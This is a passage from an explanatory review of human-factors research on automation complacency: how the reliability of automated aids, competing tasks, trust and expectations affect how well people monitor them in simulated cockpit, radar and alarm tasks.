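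Failures of the aid were also rarer than malfunctions in the manual practice. People tend to miss rare signals, so participants might have caught a smaller share of the aid's failures even if they had checked the gauges just as carefully.

Parasuraman and colleagues replied that if the rate of signals were driving the results, the constant group with seven failures per block should have done better than the constant group with two, but the two did not differ. With only six in each group, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. May and colleagues later reported a difference in the predicted direction.

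The rarity of failures cannot explain why people with an alternating aid caught 82% of them and people with a constant aid caught only 33%, because failures were equally rare in the two conditions overall. Over the ten automated blocks, people with an alternating aid had 45 failures to catch, and people with constant aids had either 20 or 70, which also averages 45. In the last two blocks, the aid was switched off and everyone had 16 malfunctions per block, but the people who had used a constant aid still did worse.

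This does not fully answer the objection as it applies to the manual baseline. Users of the alternating aid and participants with no other tasks caught most failures even though failures were rare. But rarity might do more harm when someone is busy and the aid's behavior never changes. A proper test would have people monitor by hand with only seven malfunctions per block, which nobody in the Navy experiment did.

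The signals also may not have been rare in the relevant sense. The pointers shifted 16 times in every block, whichever aid a participant had, but shifts without a red warning light became rarer. Someone who kept looking at the gauges would have seen plenty of shifted pointers, though they might have learned from the red lights that most of these needed no response.

Fatigue is a smaller worry, because everyone worked for the same length of time and the users of the alternating aid got better. In the Navy report's other experiment, people worked for four half-hour sessions, returning to manual control after each ten-minute spell of automation, and showed no significant loss in performance. A paper in Morrison reports that they performed 3.75% better on average after the automated spell than before it. Two hours of these tasks do not seem to be enough for fatigue to make people perform badly.

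### What is left of the prerequisite claim

The claim that complacency requires a reliable aid is false if people become complacent with even one kind of unreliable aid. Users of the low-reliability aid in the Navy experiment probably caught far fewer of its failures than they would have caught by hand. This is good but not conclusive evidence against the claim, because the direct evidence comes from about six people, and the instructions and the rarity of failures could explain some of the shortfall. The study by May and colleagues adds to the evidence against the claim, but it came from the same research group and probably used similar methods.

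The evidence against the prerequisite claim is stronger if "mostly reliable" is judged by the standards of a real cockpit. Even the high-reliability aid failed once every five minutes on average, and the low-reliability aid about once every 86 seconds. By those standards, everyone with a constant aid was using an unreliable one. The evidence then comes from about 12 people, whose average detection rate was less than half the manual rate.

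One could defend the claim by saying that complacency requires only an aid that seems reliable, and the low-reliability aid may have seemed so. The Navy report does not record what participants believed about their aid, so it cannot refute this version. But this version should still concern designers, because it implies that a poor aid can produce complacency if its users miss enough of its failures to think well of it.

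The experiment does not show that reliability is irrelevant, so the graded claim could still be true. Parasuraman and colleagues tested only two constant levels of reliability and limited their conclusion to that range. They could also have missed a difference of 20 points or more between the groups. Even users of the high-reliability aid had 20 chances in 100 minutes to learn that it could fail. Many real aids fail so seldom that a user may go years without such a chance, and the experiment cannot show how well people monitor such an aid. Bagheri and Jamieson later replicated the experiment, and other researchers have compared reliability levels more directly.

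## How much does reliability still matter, and is there a lower limit?

The Navy researchers found no significant difference between their two constant aids, but later researchers who compared levels of reliability often found one. When Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) replicated the Navy experiment in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, people detected significantly more failures with the low-reliability aid than with the high-reliability one.

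That supports the graded claim, but a less reliable aid also gives its user more failures to find. To tell whether people check a less reliable aid more, researchers have to measure checking directly, by tracking eye movements or counting how often people consult the raw information.

Knowing an aid's reliability may not change how people monitor it. Schuler recounts that Bagheri and Jamieson also told MATB participants what share of malfunctions the aid detected, and that these participants did no better than people in an earlier study who had not been told.

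### From 50% to 99.7% reliability

In a 2018 experiment on the MATB-II, participants supervised automation that was 50% or 90% reliable over three half-hour trials. They monitored worse when it was more reliable. Their trust in the automation seemed to make little difference to their monitoring, which suggests that reliability did not harm monitoring mainly by raising trust.

Bailey and Scerbo tested much more reliable automation in two studies that Bailey described in his dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (2004). Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several cockpit displays for failures. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014) report in *Operators’ Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* that the automation was 87%, 98% or 99.7% reliable, and that people worked with it for three sessions of about 100 minutes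 each. As reliability rose, participants trusted the automation more, missed more of its failures and took longer to react to the failures they noticed.

If these percentages are shares of malfunctions handled, the three systems missed about one in eight, one in 50 and one in 333, so two of them were far better than any aid in the Navy experiment. Monitoring can evidently still get worse as reliability rises above 87%. But failures also become extremely rare at these levels, so the results can't show how much of the decline comes from users' confidence in the automation and how much from the difficulty of spotting any rare event.

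Bailey found that people who reported more trust, more confidence and more frequent use of automation monitored worse overall. This is a correlation, and it fits poorly with the 2018 result. The monitoring task's complexity was also among the strongest influences, so reliability alone would not have predicted how well someone monitored.

Accounts of these studies differ on the effect of experience. Bailey reported that people got steadily worse at monitoring the highly reliable systems as they gained experience, but Onnasch and colleagues write that time on task had no effect on the results. Bailey's own account should carry more weight. If it is right, a half-hour experiment will overstate how well people monitor a very reliable system after a few hours of use.

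Counting how often people check avoids the problem of rare failures, because people can look at a gauge whether or not anything is wrong. Schuler pooled 22 studies in which people did at least two tasks at once, one of them with an imperfect aid. The more often an aid's silence was right, the more often people accepted the silence without checking (a regression coefficient of 0.89) and the less often they consulted the raw information (−0.90). The first estimate comes from 82 data points in nine articles, but the second comes from only 20 data points in two articles, so its exact size is very uncertain.

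### Four alarms and a manual group

Most of these experiments compared two or three levels of reliability, too few to show how checking varies with reliability. Checking might fall steadily as reliability rises, as Lee and See's account of trust implies. Or people might rely on an aid either fully or not at all, and switch abruptly at some level.

*Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2012) compared four levels of alarm reliability with a manual group that had no alarm. Sixty-five engineering students, 13 in each group, practised on the MATB for ten minutes and then worked for three ten-minute blocks. The tracking, fuel and monitoring tasks counted equally. In the four alarm groups, a red alert warned of malfunctions, but participants still had to find the faulty gauge and press its key. There were no false alarms, so reliability was the share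 of malfunctions that the alarm signalled.

The table shows the results. The total number of failures in each group follows from the design: three blocks for each of 13 people.

| Malfunctions signalled | Failures left per block | Failures left in the whole group | Failures detected | Users' average estimate of reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 of 16 (68.75%) | 5 | 195 | 74.87% | 66.77% |
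| 12 of 16 (75%) | 4 | 156 | 70.51% | 72.38% |
| 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 2 | 78 | 57.69% | 80.08% |
| 15 of 16 (93.75%) | 1 | 39 | 51.28% | 87.08% |

The detection rate was almost 24 percentage points lower with the most reliable alarm than with the least reliable one, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

This is weak evidence that reliability made no difference. Each of the 13 people with the most reliable alarm had only three failures to detect in the whole experiment, so their detection rate of 51.28% means they caught 20 out of 39. If someone has an even chance of catching each of three failures, luck alone gives their score a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. For someone with 15 failures and a three-in-four chance of catching each, the standard deviation is about 11 points.

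The statistical test also checked only for any difference among the four groups, without accounting for their order. The averages fell in exactly the order that the graded claim predicts, which would happen by chance about one time in 24 if reliability had no effect. Taken with the other studies, the downward trend is probably real.

The eye-tracking results are stronger. People with the two most reliable alarms spent a small, steady share of their looking time on the gauges. The share was somewhat higher with the 75% alarm, and with the 68.75% alarm it rose from block to block, much as in the manual group. The groups differed significantly in how this share changed over the session. People with the two most reliable alarms also spent more time looking at the tracking task. The number of separate looks at the gauges did not differ significantly between groups, so people with more reliable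 alarms seem to have taken shorter looks rather than fewer.

Each alert sent people to the gauges to find the fault, and the best alarm gave the most alerts. Its users still spent less time on the gauges, so their unprompted checking may have fallen by more than these figures suggest. In a drone simulation, people likewise looked more often and for longer at automation that was 50% reliable than at automation that was 95% reliable.

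People who miss an aid's failures can overestimate its reliability. If users had counted only the failures they noticed, they would have put the 68.75% alarm at about 75% and the 93.75% alarm at about 97%, but they put them at 67% and 87%. People with the two best alarms watched the gauges less than the other groups did, and overestimating the alarms can't explain this because they significantly underestimated them. Overestimating the aid might still explain complacency in the Navy experiment, where people with a constant aid missed two thirds of the failures.

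Onnasch and colleagues' 87.5% alarm missed the same share of malfunctions as the Navy's high-reliability aid. Their participants caught 58% of the failures, while people with the Navy's constant-reliability aids caught about 33% on average. That gap is as large as the one between the best and worst alarms in the 2012 experiment. The Navy researchers had told people to concentrate on the other tasks, their aid corrected faults by itself, and their sessions lasted much longer. Any of these differences could matter as much as a large change in reliability.

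People may also respond to a system as a whole rather than to the reliability of each part. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people supervised several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Participants detected failures about equally well at all three levels and divided their attention fairly evenly among the displays. They did worse when the workload was high. This is an exception to the graded claim, but a limited one, because each participant had to work out which display was the poor one while watching the others, whereas participants in the MATB experiments had one aid to judge. The harder task is more realistic for a cockpit or control room with many automated displays.

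### Do people watch a poor aid as closely as no aid at all?

The 2012 experiment raises the possibility that there is a lower limit after all, somewhere around the reliability of its alarm that missed five of every 16 malfunctions. Detection rates alone could not reveal this possibility. People with that alarm came to spend about as much of their looking time on the gauges as people with no alarm did, so they showed no clear sign of complacency, if complacency means paying too little attention.

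Christopher Wickens and colleagues reported similar evidence from a drone simulation in 2005. As Onnasch and colleagues recount, one group had an alarm that was 60% reliable and whose errors were misses. Compared with people who had no alarm, this group looked more at the task the alarm supported, at the expense of their other tasks, yet performed worse on the supported task.

Those people were complacent if complacency means missing failures, but not if it means paying too little attention. The result also shows that people can do worse than the manual baseline while looking at the gauges more, so the low detection rate with the 56.25% aid in the Navy experiment may not have come entirely from looking too little. Looking too little is still the likelier explanation there, since people with the alternating aid caught 82% of failures on the same display.

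The evidence for a sharp limit near 70% is thin, consisting largely of 13 people whose looking times resembled those of the manual group. Onnasch and colleagues add that this group's extra monitoring hurt its tracking, which got worse while everyone else's improved. But the group had begun with the best tracking score of the five, and by the third block all five were about equal. The group therefore lost little more than its early lead, which may have been due to chance. Workload ratings also did not differ significantly between the groups, though one might expect a difference if the poor alarm had demanded exceptional effort.

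May and colleagues, by contrast, found that people with an unreliable aid still detected fewer failures than people working by hand. If there is a level of reliability below which complacency disappears, it probably depends on the conditions. People who give all their tasks equal weight may watch a poor alarm as closely as they would watch the gauges without one, while those told to concentrate on another task may neglect an even less reliable aid.

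### The 70% cutoff

Researchers most often cite a different lower limit, the reliability below which an aid is worse than no aid. It comes from a 2007 review by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, which put it at about 70%.

According to Rein and colleagues, the two researchers arrived at it by collecting experiments that compared people using an imperfect aid with people working without one. The users had to have access to all the raw information that the aid had, and to know from training or a warning that the aid made mistakes. Rein and colleagues count 16 qualifying studies, with 35 comparisons between them. Some comparisons measured performance on the task that the aid supported, and others on a task that people were doing at the same time.

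Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. In a few studies that tested several levels of reliability, they gave a 2 or −2 when people did significantly better or worse with one aid than with another that itself differed significantly from no aid. They then fitted a straight line relating the scores to reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

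Later accounts report the uncertainty around the cutoff inconsistently. Onnasch and colleagues give the interval as 65% to 75%. Some accounts give the standard error as 14 points, but that is the full width of the interval from 63% to 77%. With a standard error that large, the cutoff would mean very little, because the 95% interval would run from about 43% to 97%.

The scoring method is crude because it relies on statistical significance, which depends partly on the number of participants. An aid that did serious harm in a small experiment could score 0, while one that did trivial harm in a large experiment could score −1.

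Rein and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a measure of how large each difference was. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of people's scores, so a *d* of 1 means that people did better with the aid by one standard deviation. They kept nine of the original studies and added three, which gave them 34 comparisons. The line that fitted best was

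*d* = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64.

The line crosses zero, where an aid neither improves nor worsens performance, at a reliability of 4.64/7.11, or about 65%. On average, an aid that was 80% reliable improved performance by about one standard deviation. But reliability accounted for only 24% of the variation between comparisons, so many aids did much better or worse than the line predicts.

To measure the uncertainty in the 65% estimate, the researchers drew a million random samples from their 34 comparisons and fitted a line to each. The middle 95% of the crossing points ran from 39% to 72%. This range may be too narrow, because the method treated the comparisons as independent even though many came from the same studies.

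The cutoff also depends heavily on two of the 12 studies, the only ones that found an aid made people worse on average at any level of reliability. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without them, the line would have no crossing point within the data. The new analysis supports the idea that more reliable aids help more, and its best estimate of the cutoff is close to the old one, but it does not support treating 70% as a known limit.

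The studies that Rein and colleagues left out include the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh and the 1996 single-failure experiment by Molloy and Parasuraman. They judged that the manual conditions in these studies were not comparable enough with the automated ones. This adds to the doubts about the manual baseline in the Navy experiment.

### Other tasks and the raw data

Aids of nearly the same reliability had very different effects in different settings. The table lists comparisons from Rein and colleagues at and near the proposed cutoff. A positive *d* means people did better with the aid.

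| Reliability | Setting | Task on which performance was measured | *d* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | Simulated aircraft flight | One of several, not the main one | −2.37 to 0.37 |
| 64% | Simulated drone operation | One of several, not the main one | −0.78 to −0.42 |
| 67% | Artificial visual search | The only task | 2.89 and 3.23 |
| 67% | Air traffic control | The main one of several | 0.07 |
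| 70% | Simulated helicopter flight | One of several, not the main one | 0.00 and 0.97 |
| 71% | Car driving | The only task | 1.07 |

All the harm occurred where people had several tasks. A person with one task and a view of the raw data can use a poor aid as a hint about where to look first, and correct it when it is wrong. An aid that is 67% reliable can be very useful in that situation. A person who is also flying an aircraft may have no time to correct the aid, or may correct it and fly badly. The settings differ in other ways too, so the table is only suggestive evidence that workload explains the harm, but it shows that 70% can't be a general lower limit.

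In the 2012 alarm experiment, the 68.75% alarm was slightly below the cutoff, but people who had it still did better on the monitoring task than people with no alarm, when the alarm's detections were counted along with their own. They could see the gauges throughout. Every study in Wickens and Dixon's review also let users see the raw data, so the review provides no evidence about whether the cutoff applies to users who see only the aid's output.

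A simple calculation shows why the cutoff should vary. Suppose that an aid catches a share *r* of malfunctions and never gives a false alarm, and that its user catches a share *h* of the ones it misses. Together they catch *r* + (1 − *r*)*h*. If the same person would catch a share *m* by hand, the aid makes detection worse when

*r* < (*m* − *h*) / (1 − *h*).

With the average rates from the Navy experiment, *m* is 0.75 and *h* is 0.33, so the cutoff is 63%. Experienced pilots tested in the same laboratory caught 70% by hand and 55% with the automation, which puts their cutoff at 33%. If people watched as well with the aid as without it, the cutoff would be zero, and even a very poor aid would help a little.

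The cutoff is therefore partly a result of complacency. The less a user checks, the more reliable the aid has to be to make up for it. Extra tasks make people worse both at monitoring by hand and at catching the aid's failures, and they raise the cutoff when they make people enough worse at catching failures. The calculation leaves out false alarms and any effect on the other tasks, so its agreement with the published 65% and 70% is partly luck.

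It also shows why the cutoff can't serve as a lower limit on complacency. An aid above the cutoff can produce plenty of complacency and still be worth having. The Navy's high-reliability aid caught 87.5% of malfunctions, so it could improve the overall result even if its users missed most of the rest. Below the cutoff, people may do badly because they check the aid too much rather than too little. Onnasch and colleagues describe experiments by Dixon and colleagues in which people whose alarms missed many events kept up their performance on the supported task by moving attention to it, but did worse on their other tasks than people with no alarm.

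Other people keep relying on a poor aid when they would do better to ignore it. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, conclude from earlier experiments that people depend less on an aid as it gets worse, but that some dependence may continue below about 75% reliability, even where it harms them. The graded claim predicts this, because if reliance declines gradually with reliability, it won't stop at the point where the aid ceases to be useful.

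### The same percentage, counted differently

Onnasch and colleagues suggest that the change they saw between 68.75% and 75% partly supports Wickens and Dixon's cutoff of 70%, but the two measures differ. The 2012 figures are the share of malfunctions that the alarm signalled. Wickens and Dixon meant to use the share of all judgements that were correct, including correct silences. If 16 of 100 intervals contain a malfunction, an alarm that signals 11 of them and never sounds falsely catches 68.75% of malfunctions but is 95% reliable by Wickens and Dixon's measure.

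Wickens and Dixon's figure combines studies that treated correct silences differently. Rein and colleagues point out that some of these studies counted none, while in others correct silences made up as much as 95% of events. This difference can change an aid's score greatly. When Rein and colleagues scored the air traffic conflict probe on two sets of traffic data, its best scores were 95% to 97% when they counted every correct silence and 19% to 33% when they counted none.

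One aid in their collection, from an artificial detection task, was 95% reliable by the overall count but caught only 40% of the events. By the Navy's count, it would have been worse than any aid in the MATB experiments described so far. People still did moderately better with it than without it, by 0.43 and 0.50 standard deviations in two comparisons.

The kind of error matters as well as the number. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a tracking task while watching for aircraft on a collision course, with an alert that judged 75% of aircraft correctly. In every 80 aircraft, the alert made ten misses and ten false alarms in one experiment, and four misses and 16 false alarms in the other. By the Navy's count, it was 78% reliable in the first and 91% in the second. The pilots were less inclined to act on the alert that gave more false alarms, but they judged conflicts more accurately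 and tracked better with it. Presumably they could go longer without checking the traffic display because they knew the alert seldom missed a conflict.

Foroughi and colleagues similarly found that participants failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. Unlike a miss, a false alarm prompts the user to look. With two equally reliable aids, users can therefore leave very different numbers of errors uncorrected, depending on which kind each aid makes.

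The table sets out what the percentages in this section refer to.

| Research | Levels of reliability | What the percentage counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Navy experiment and its replications | 56.25% and 87.5% | Malfunctions that the aid catches |
| Onnasch and colleagues | 68.75% to 93.75% | Malfunctions that the alarm signals |
| Bailey and Scerbo | 87% to 99.7% | Probably failures that the automation handles, since its errors were misses |
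| Foroughi and colleagues | 70%, 85% and 95% | Performance with both misses and false alarms among the errors |
| Wickens and Colcombe | 75% | All aircraft that the alert judges correctly |
| Wickens and Dixon, Rein and colleagues | Cutoffs of 70% and 65% | All correct judgements, though some studies leave out correct silences |
| Schuler's pooled studies | A range | Alerts that are right and silences that are right, separately |

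This problem does not affect comparisons within one experiment, because the experimenters counted every aid in the same way. The graded claim depends mainly on such comparisons. But a common threshold at 70% requires percentages from different experiments to mean the same thing, and a designer applying it to a new aid would first have to decide which of the aid's silences to count.

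## What produces complacency if high reliability does not?

Two changes to the experiments at the Catholic University of America nearly removed complacency without making the aid worse. People with no other task caught almost every failure, and people whose aid alternated between high and low reliability caught most of them. These results suggest that competing work and constant reliability contribute to complacency. Researchers have also attributed it to people's expectations of machines and to the way an aid seems to take over some of the responsibility and effort.

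### Competing work

In the MATB, a person who neglects the manual tasks soon sees the result, because the tracking target drifts off centre at once and an untended fuel tank runs low. Neglecting the gauges has no visible effect, because the green light stays on and the fault clears after ten seconds. Someone who deals with whatever looks most urgent will therefore favour the joystick and the pumps, even if the aid is poor.

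A modest shift of attention can make a person miss many more faults, even if they still check the gauges regularly. Suppose that a person glances at the gauges every *T* seconds and always recognises a displaced pointer. If *T* is more than ten, they catch a ten-second fault with probability 10/*T*. Glancing about every 13 seconds would catch about 75% of faults, which was the manual rate in the Navy experiment. Glancing every 30 seconds would catch 33%, the average rate with the constant aids. This is only an estimate, because real people don't look on a schedule and sometimes look without noticing.

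An earlier experiment, reported in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, did not include the joystick and pumps. Thackray and Touchstone (1989) expected people to become dependent on an aid over a two-hour session. Forty students watched a simulated radar screen with 16 aircraft on two flight paths, looking for pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on the same path. Half had an aid that flagged these pairs. It flagged 22 of the 24 pairs (92%), so it was slightly more reliable than the better Navy aid. The two it missed were real conflicts, one about 15 minutes into the session and one near the end.

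The students with the aid caught 35 of the 40 conflicts that the aid missed, and the students without it caught 36 of the same 40. Everyone caught the early conflict. The late misses were about equally common in both groups, so two hours of watching probably caused them. The groups were too small to rule out a modest effect of the aid, but a drop like the one in the Navy experiment, from 75% to 33%, would have been hard to overlook.

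The aid did slow students down at first. Those who had it took 28.2 seconds on average to notice the early conflict, compared with 14.1 seconds for those working by hand. By the late conflict the times were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, and the difference was no longer significant. The gap closed mainly because the students working by hand slowed down, although Prinzel describes the aided students as speeding up. If noticing a failure late counts as complacency, the aided students showed some early on. Each conflict stayed on the screen for 90 seconds, and with a shorter limit some of the late detections would have been misses.

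Thackray and Touchstone suggested that detection rates were good because the students had taken seriously the instruction to act as a backup to the computer, and they cautioned that longer periods of monitoring might give a different result. Parasuraman and Manzey later offered a different explanation, that the students had no other task. This fits the 1993 experiment in which people only had to watch the gauges, but another feature of the radar task may also have helped. The students had to spot altitude readings that had turned into three Xs, which the aid never flagged, so they had to keep scanning the aircraft data whatever they thought of the aid. Both groups found these readings equally fast.

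Boredom is a less convincing cause. The students' average boredom rose from 3.1 to 6.1 on a nine-point scale over the two hours, with no significant difference between the groups, yet the aid barely affected how many conflicts they caught. Singh, Singh and colleagues, in *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems*, report that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh also considered complacency distinct from boredom and from low workload. They cite one dissenter, Braby, Harris and Muir (1993), who thought low workload could lead to complacency. That may be true of long, quiet watches, but the MATB results suggest the opposite.

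### Where people look

If competing work draws attention away from an aid, we would expect people who miss its failures to look less at the raw information. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested this with experienced controllers in a simulation of airspace where pilots and controllers share decisions. The controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload when a decision aid reliably warned them of conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than when they worked without it.

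According to Merritt and colleagues, the operators who missed the aid's errors had looked less at the radar display, the part of the screen that showed the aircraft themselves, than those who caught them. This is a correlation among people who all had the same aid, so a difference in reliability can't explain it. The finding also means that an aid can harm monitoring even by professionals.

Operators can look in the right direction and still monitor poorly, though. Singh and colleagues (1997) moved the MATB gauges to the centre of the screen, but the problem persisted. Duley and colleagues (1997) superimposed the gauges on the tracking display, so that anyone following the target also had the gauges in view, but monitoring of the automated task was still poor.

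People can stop paying attention to something while still looking at it, as when a driver looks at a road sign and does not take it in. Singh and colleagues therefore describe complacency as a failure of attention rather than of visual scanning. This would help explain why people with a poor alarm in the drone simulation looked more at the task it supported and still did worse. But moving a display shows only that the gauges were within sight. A person following a target may not see a small pointer clearly even when it is nearby, and overlapping displays can be hard to read. The layout experiments make inattention likely but do not prove that people looked straight at a fault and missed it.

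### An aid that never changes

Everyone had the same joystick and pump tasks, so competing work cannot explain why people watched the alternating aid so much better than the constant ones. The Catholic University researchers attributed the difference to premature cognitive commitment. This is Harvard psychologist Ellen Langer's term for accepting a first impression uncritically and later relying on it without reconsidering it, even when it has come to matter.

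In a 1981 experiment, Benzion Chanowitz and Langer had people read about an invented perceptual disorder and later led them to believe they had it. Those who at first had little reason to think about the disorder did worse on later tests than those prompted to think about coping with it.

Something similar could happen in the first minutes of a MATB session. The participant, busy with the manual tasks, sees the red light come on and the computer correct a fault, and concludes that the gauges need little attention. Even the low-reliability aid can give this impression, because the red light signals only its successes. If the aid then behaves the same way for 100 minutes, the participant has little reason to reconsider.

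The alternating aid's reliability changes every ten minutes, which gives people a reason to doubt it. Its red light comes on about every 43 seconds in a good block and every 67 seconds in a poor one, while unflagged faults rise from two to seven. Someone who notices either change may start to wonder what else the aid is missing. A steadily mediocre aid never prompts that question because its performance doesn't shift.

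The change in reliability itself seems to have affected how well people monitored the aid. If people checked an aid only as closely as its worst spell had taught them to, they should have monitored the constant low-reliability aid better than the good one, because it was always at that worst level. The Navy researchers did not find that people monitored it significantly better.

An experiment by Mouloua, Parasuraman and Molloy (1993), which Singh and colleagues describe, interrupted the routine in another way. Some participants took over the gauges by hand for ten minutes in the middle of the session, and afterwards they caught more of the aid's failures. The aid caught 87.5% of malfunctions throughout, so a change in reliability can't account for the improvement. Complacency may be a habit that an interruption can break or, more simply, ten minutes with 16 malfunctions to find may have made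 people better at spotting them.

If an aid starts badly, people can apparently keep a low opinion of it even after it improves. In an online experiment, an aid advised people whether a picture was mostly blue or mostly orange. Trust fell among people whose aid began at 50% reliability, even though the aid improved in steps to 100%. Trust rose in another group, whose aid began at 70%.

If early impressions persist, people who clearly see an aid's failures at the start may continue to distrust it, while those who don't may continue to neglect monitoring it. That would explain why participants monitored the Navy's low-reliability aid poorly, but it remains a guess without a record of what they believed.

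### Expectations of machines

People can form beliefs about an aid before they use it. Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) ran three experiments with nearly 275 students, who judged whether pictures of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. When asked, the students rated help from a machine more favourably than help from another person. An expectation like this doesn't require a record of success, so it could make people check too little from the start, even if the aid turns out to be poor.

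The students instead tended to rely on themselves, and they were more likely to neglect useful help from a machine than from a person. Dzindolet and colleagues explained this with a "perfect automation schema", the belief that machines perform almost flawlessly. Someone with this belief thinks highly of a machine before using it and is then disappointed by its first mistakes.

Merritt and colleagues separate this schema into high expectations and the all-or-none belief that a machine either works perfectly or is broken. Earlier research found only a low correlation between the two, and only the all-or-none belief predicted how much trust fell after an error. So a person can expect a lot from an aid and still tolerate some failures.

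In the Navy experiment, a user of the low-reliability aid who caught a third of its 70 failures would have seen about 23 of them in 100 minutes. Nobody could have kept believing the aid was perfect. At most, people still expected it to usually work. High expectations can therefore explain why people were careless with a poor aid at the start, but another factor, such as a heavy workload or invisible failures, is needed to explain an hour and a half of poor monitoring.

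### Trust and monitoring

If expectations drove complacency, people who report more trust in an aid should monitor it worse. Bailey and Scerbo found this pattern, but in the 2018 MATB-II experiment trust made little difference to monitoring. There are good reasons to expect only a weak link between the two.

Workload can draw attention away from an aid regardless of what its user thinks of it. Questions about trust can also be too broad. A MATB user can reasonably trust the red light when it comes on but doubt that nothing is wrong when it stays off, and a question about trust in the aid as a whole combines these two judgments. Questions about machines in general measure a person's opinion of a particular aid even less directly.

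Noisy measurements weaken the correlation further. If a measure's consistency runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (perfectly repeatable), the standard correction from test theory is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(consistency of questionnaire × consistency of detection score).

Suppose the true correlation between trust and detection is −0.6, the questionnaire's consistency is 0.9, and the detection score's is 0.4 because each person has only a few failures to find. The experimenter will then observe a correlation of about −0.36. These illustrative values show how a fairly strong relationship can look weak in a small experiment. A weak correlation is therefore poor evidence that trust is irrelevant, though it is better evidence that a trust questionnaire can't replace a record of what people check.

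### Shared responsibility and saved effort

People often work less hard in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Parasuraman and Manzey's review applies this idea to automation, where a person who shares a job with an aid may treat it as a colleague who has already done the checking. This could happen even with a mediocre aid, because the user only has to feel that part of the job belongs to the machine.

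If people become complacent because they share responsibility with the aid, making them answerable for the result should help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, told some participants that they would be held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and these participants made fewer errors with an automated aid. This supports the idea, though people who expect to justify themselves may try harder at any task. The aid in this research was also usually right, so the result does not show how responsibility affects people using a poor one.

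Thackray and Touchstone thought assigning responsibility had worked in their study, where the students knew backing up the computer was an important part of the task. The Navy researchers gave their participants the same duty, but those who also had to manage the joystick and pumps still missed most of a constant aid's failures. Knowing they are responsible evidently does not guarantee that people will have enough attention for the job.

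The wish to save effort is another plausible cause, because most aids are meant to reduce work and checking them adds some of it back. There is little direct evidence for this. In the survey by Merritt and colleagues, people who favoured using automation to ease a heavy workload were not significantly more likely to say they would leave it unchecked. This suggests that wanting a machine's help and being willing to neglect it are different attitudes.

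### Practice, experience and personality

More practice does not seem to solve the problem, at least in the amounts an experiment can provide. Singh and colleagues describe a 2000 study in which people practiced all three MATB tasks manually for either 30 or 60 minutes before the automation began. The longer practice did not reduce complacency, and people again monitored the automation less well when its reliability was constant than when it varied.

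In three further experiments from 2005, detection did not improve significantly with more manual practice, more practice using the automation, or feedback on performance. Reliability did affect detection in the second experiment, so an insensitive test alone does not explain why practice had no effect there. Perhaps practice makes the manual tasks easier but gives people no reason to turn their spare attention to the gauges.

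Professional experience seems to reduce complacency in some settings without removing it. Pilots in the same laboratory caught fewer malfunctions once the gauges were automated, though their decline was smaller than that of nonpilots. Metzger and Parasuraman found a similar problem in fully qualified controllers.

People also differ in how prone they are to complacency. In 1993 Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published the complacency-potential rating scale, the older questionnaire that Merritt and colleagues included in their survey. It measures attitudes that its developers grouped as confidence, reliance, trust and safety. Singh and colleagues reported an internal consistency of 0.90 and a test-retest correlation of 0.87, so people answer it consistently and their scores change little between tests. These figures don't show whether people with high scores are worse at monitoring.

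The developers thought the attitude would lead to complacent behaviour only in combination with other conditions, such as unfamiliar equipment, heavy workload, fatigue or poor communication among the crew. A confident pilot might monitor well on a quiet flight but badly in a storm.

Merritt and colleagues found several faults in the 1993 scale. Some of its questions concern technology that few people still use, such as video recorders and card catalogues. Its four groups of attitudes came from only 139 people, or about seven per question. Earlier research had found that the statistical method used to identify the groups recovered the correct grouping only 40% of the time with five people per question and 60% with ten. Above all, the scale's emphasis on trust no longer matched research that treated complacency as mainly a matter of attention.

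Their replacement scale, published in 2019, has ten questions and names no particular technology. Many describe a busy person, because the researchers suspected that almost everyone would otherwise claim to check often. The answers fell into two groups, one about easing workload and one about monitoring. The workload questions correlated moderately with the old scale, but the monitoring questions did not. The old scale may therefore have measured people's liking for automation more than their tendency to leave it unchecked.

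The monitoring questions were the best predictor in the survey, but they accounted for only about 18% of the variation in people's answers about checking (the square of the correlation of −0.42). The respondents never used an aid, so the survey also can't show whether complacency-prone people neglect poor aids as well as good ones.

Confidence in one's own ability may matter too. Prinzel concluded that people who were confident in their monitoring could be less prone to complacency, but that they also made less use of automation to manage their workload. A personality test that selected only the most confident people might therefore reduce complacency but lead to underuse of automation.

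### The 2010 model

Parasuraman and Manzey brought these causes together in their 2010 review. Their model begins with complacency potential, which they treat as a person's tendency to be inattentive with a particular automated system. It depends partly on the person's attitudes to technology and traits such as self-confidence. It also depends on how much of the job the system does, how reliable it is and how consistently it behaves.

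Complacency potential and the situation together affect attention. A heavy load of other tasks makes a person more likely to neglect the automated one, and a state such as fatigue or low motivation can have the same effect. The person's attention becomes biased, so they may fail to look at the raw information or may look at it without taking it in. This does no visible harm while the aid works, but when the aid fails, the person may miss a problem or follow wrong advice.

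Experience then strengthens or weakens the tendency. Each time someone skips a check and nothing bad happens, skipping the next one seems safer. A failure that the person notices lowers trust and encourages closer checking.

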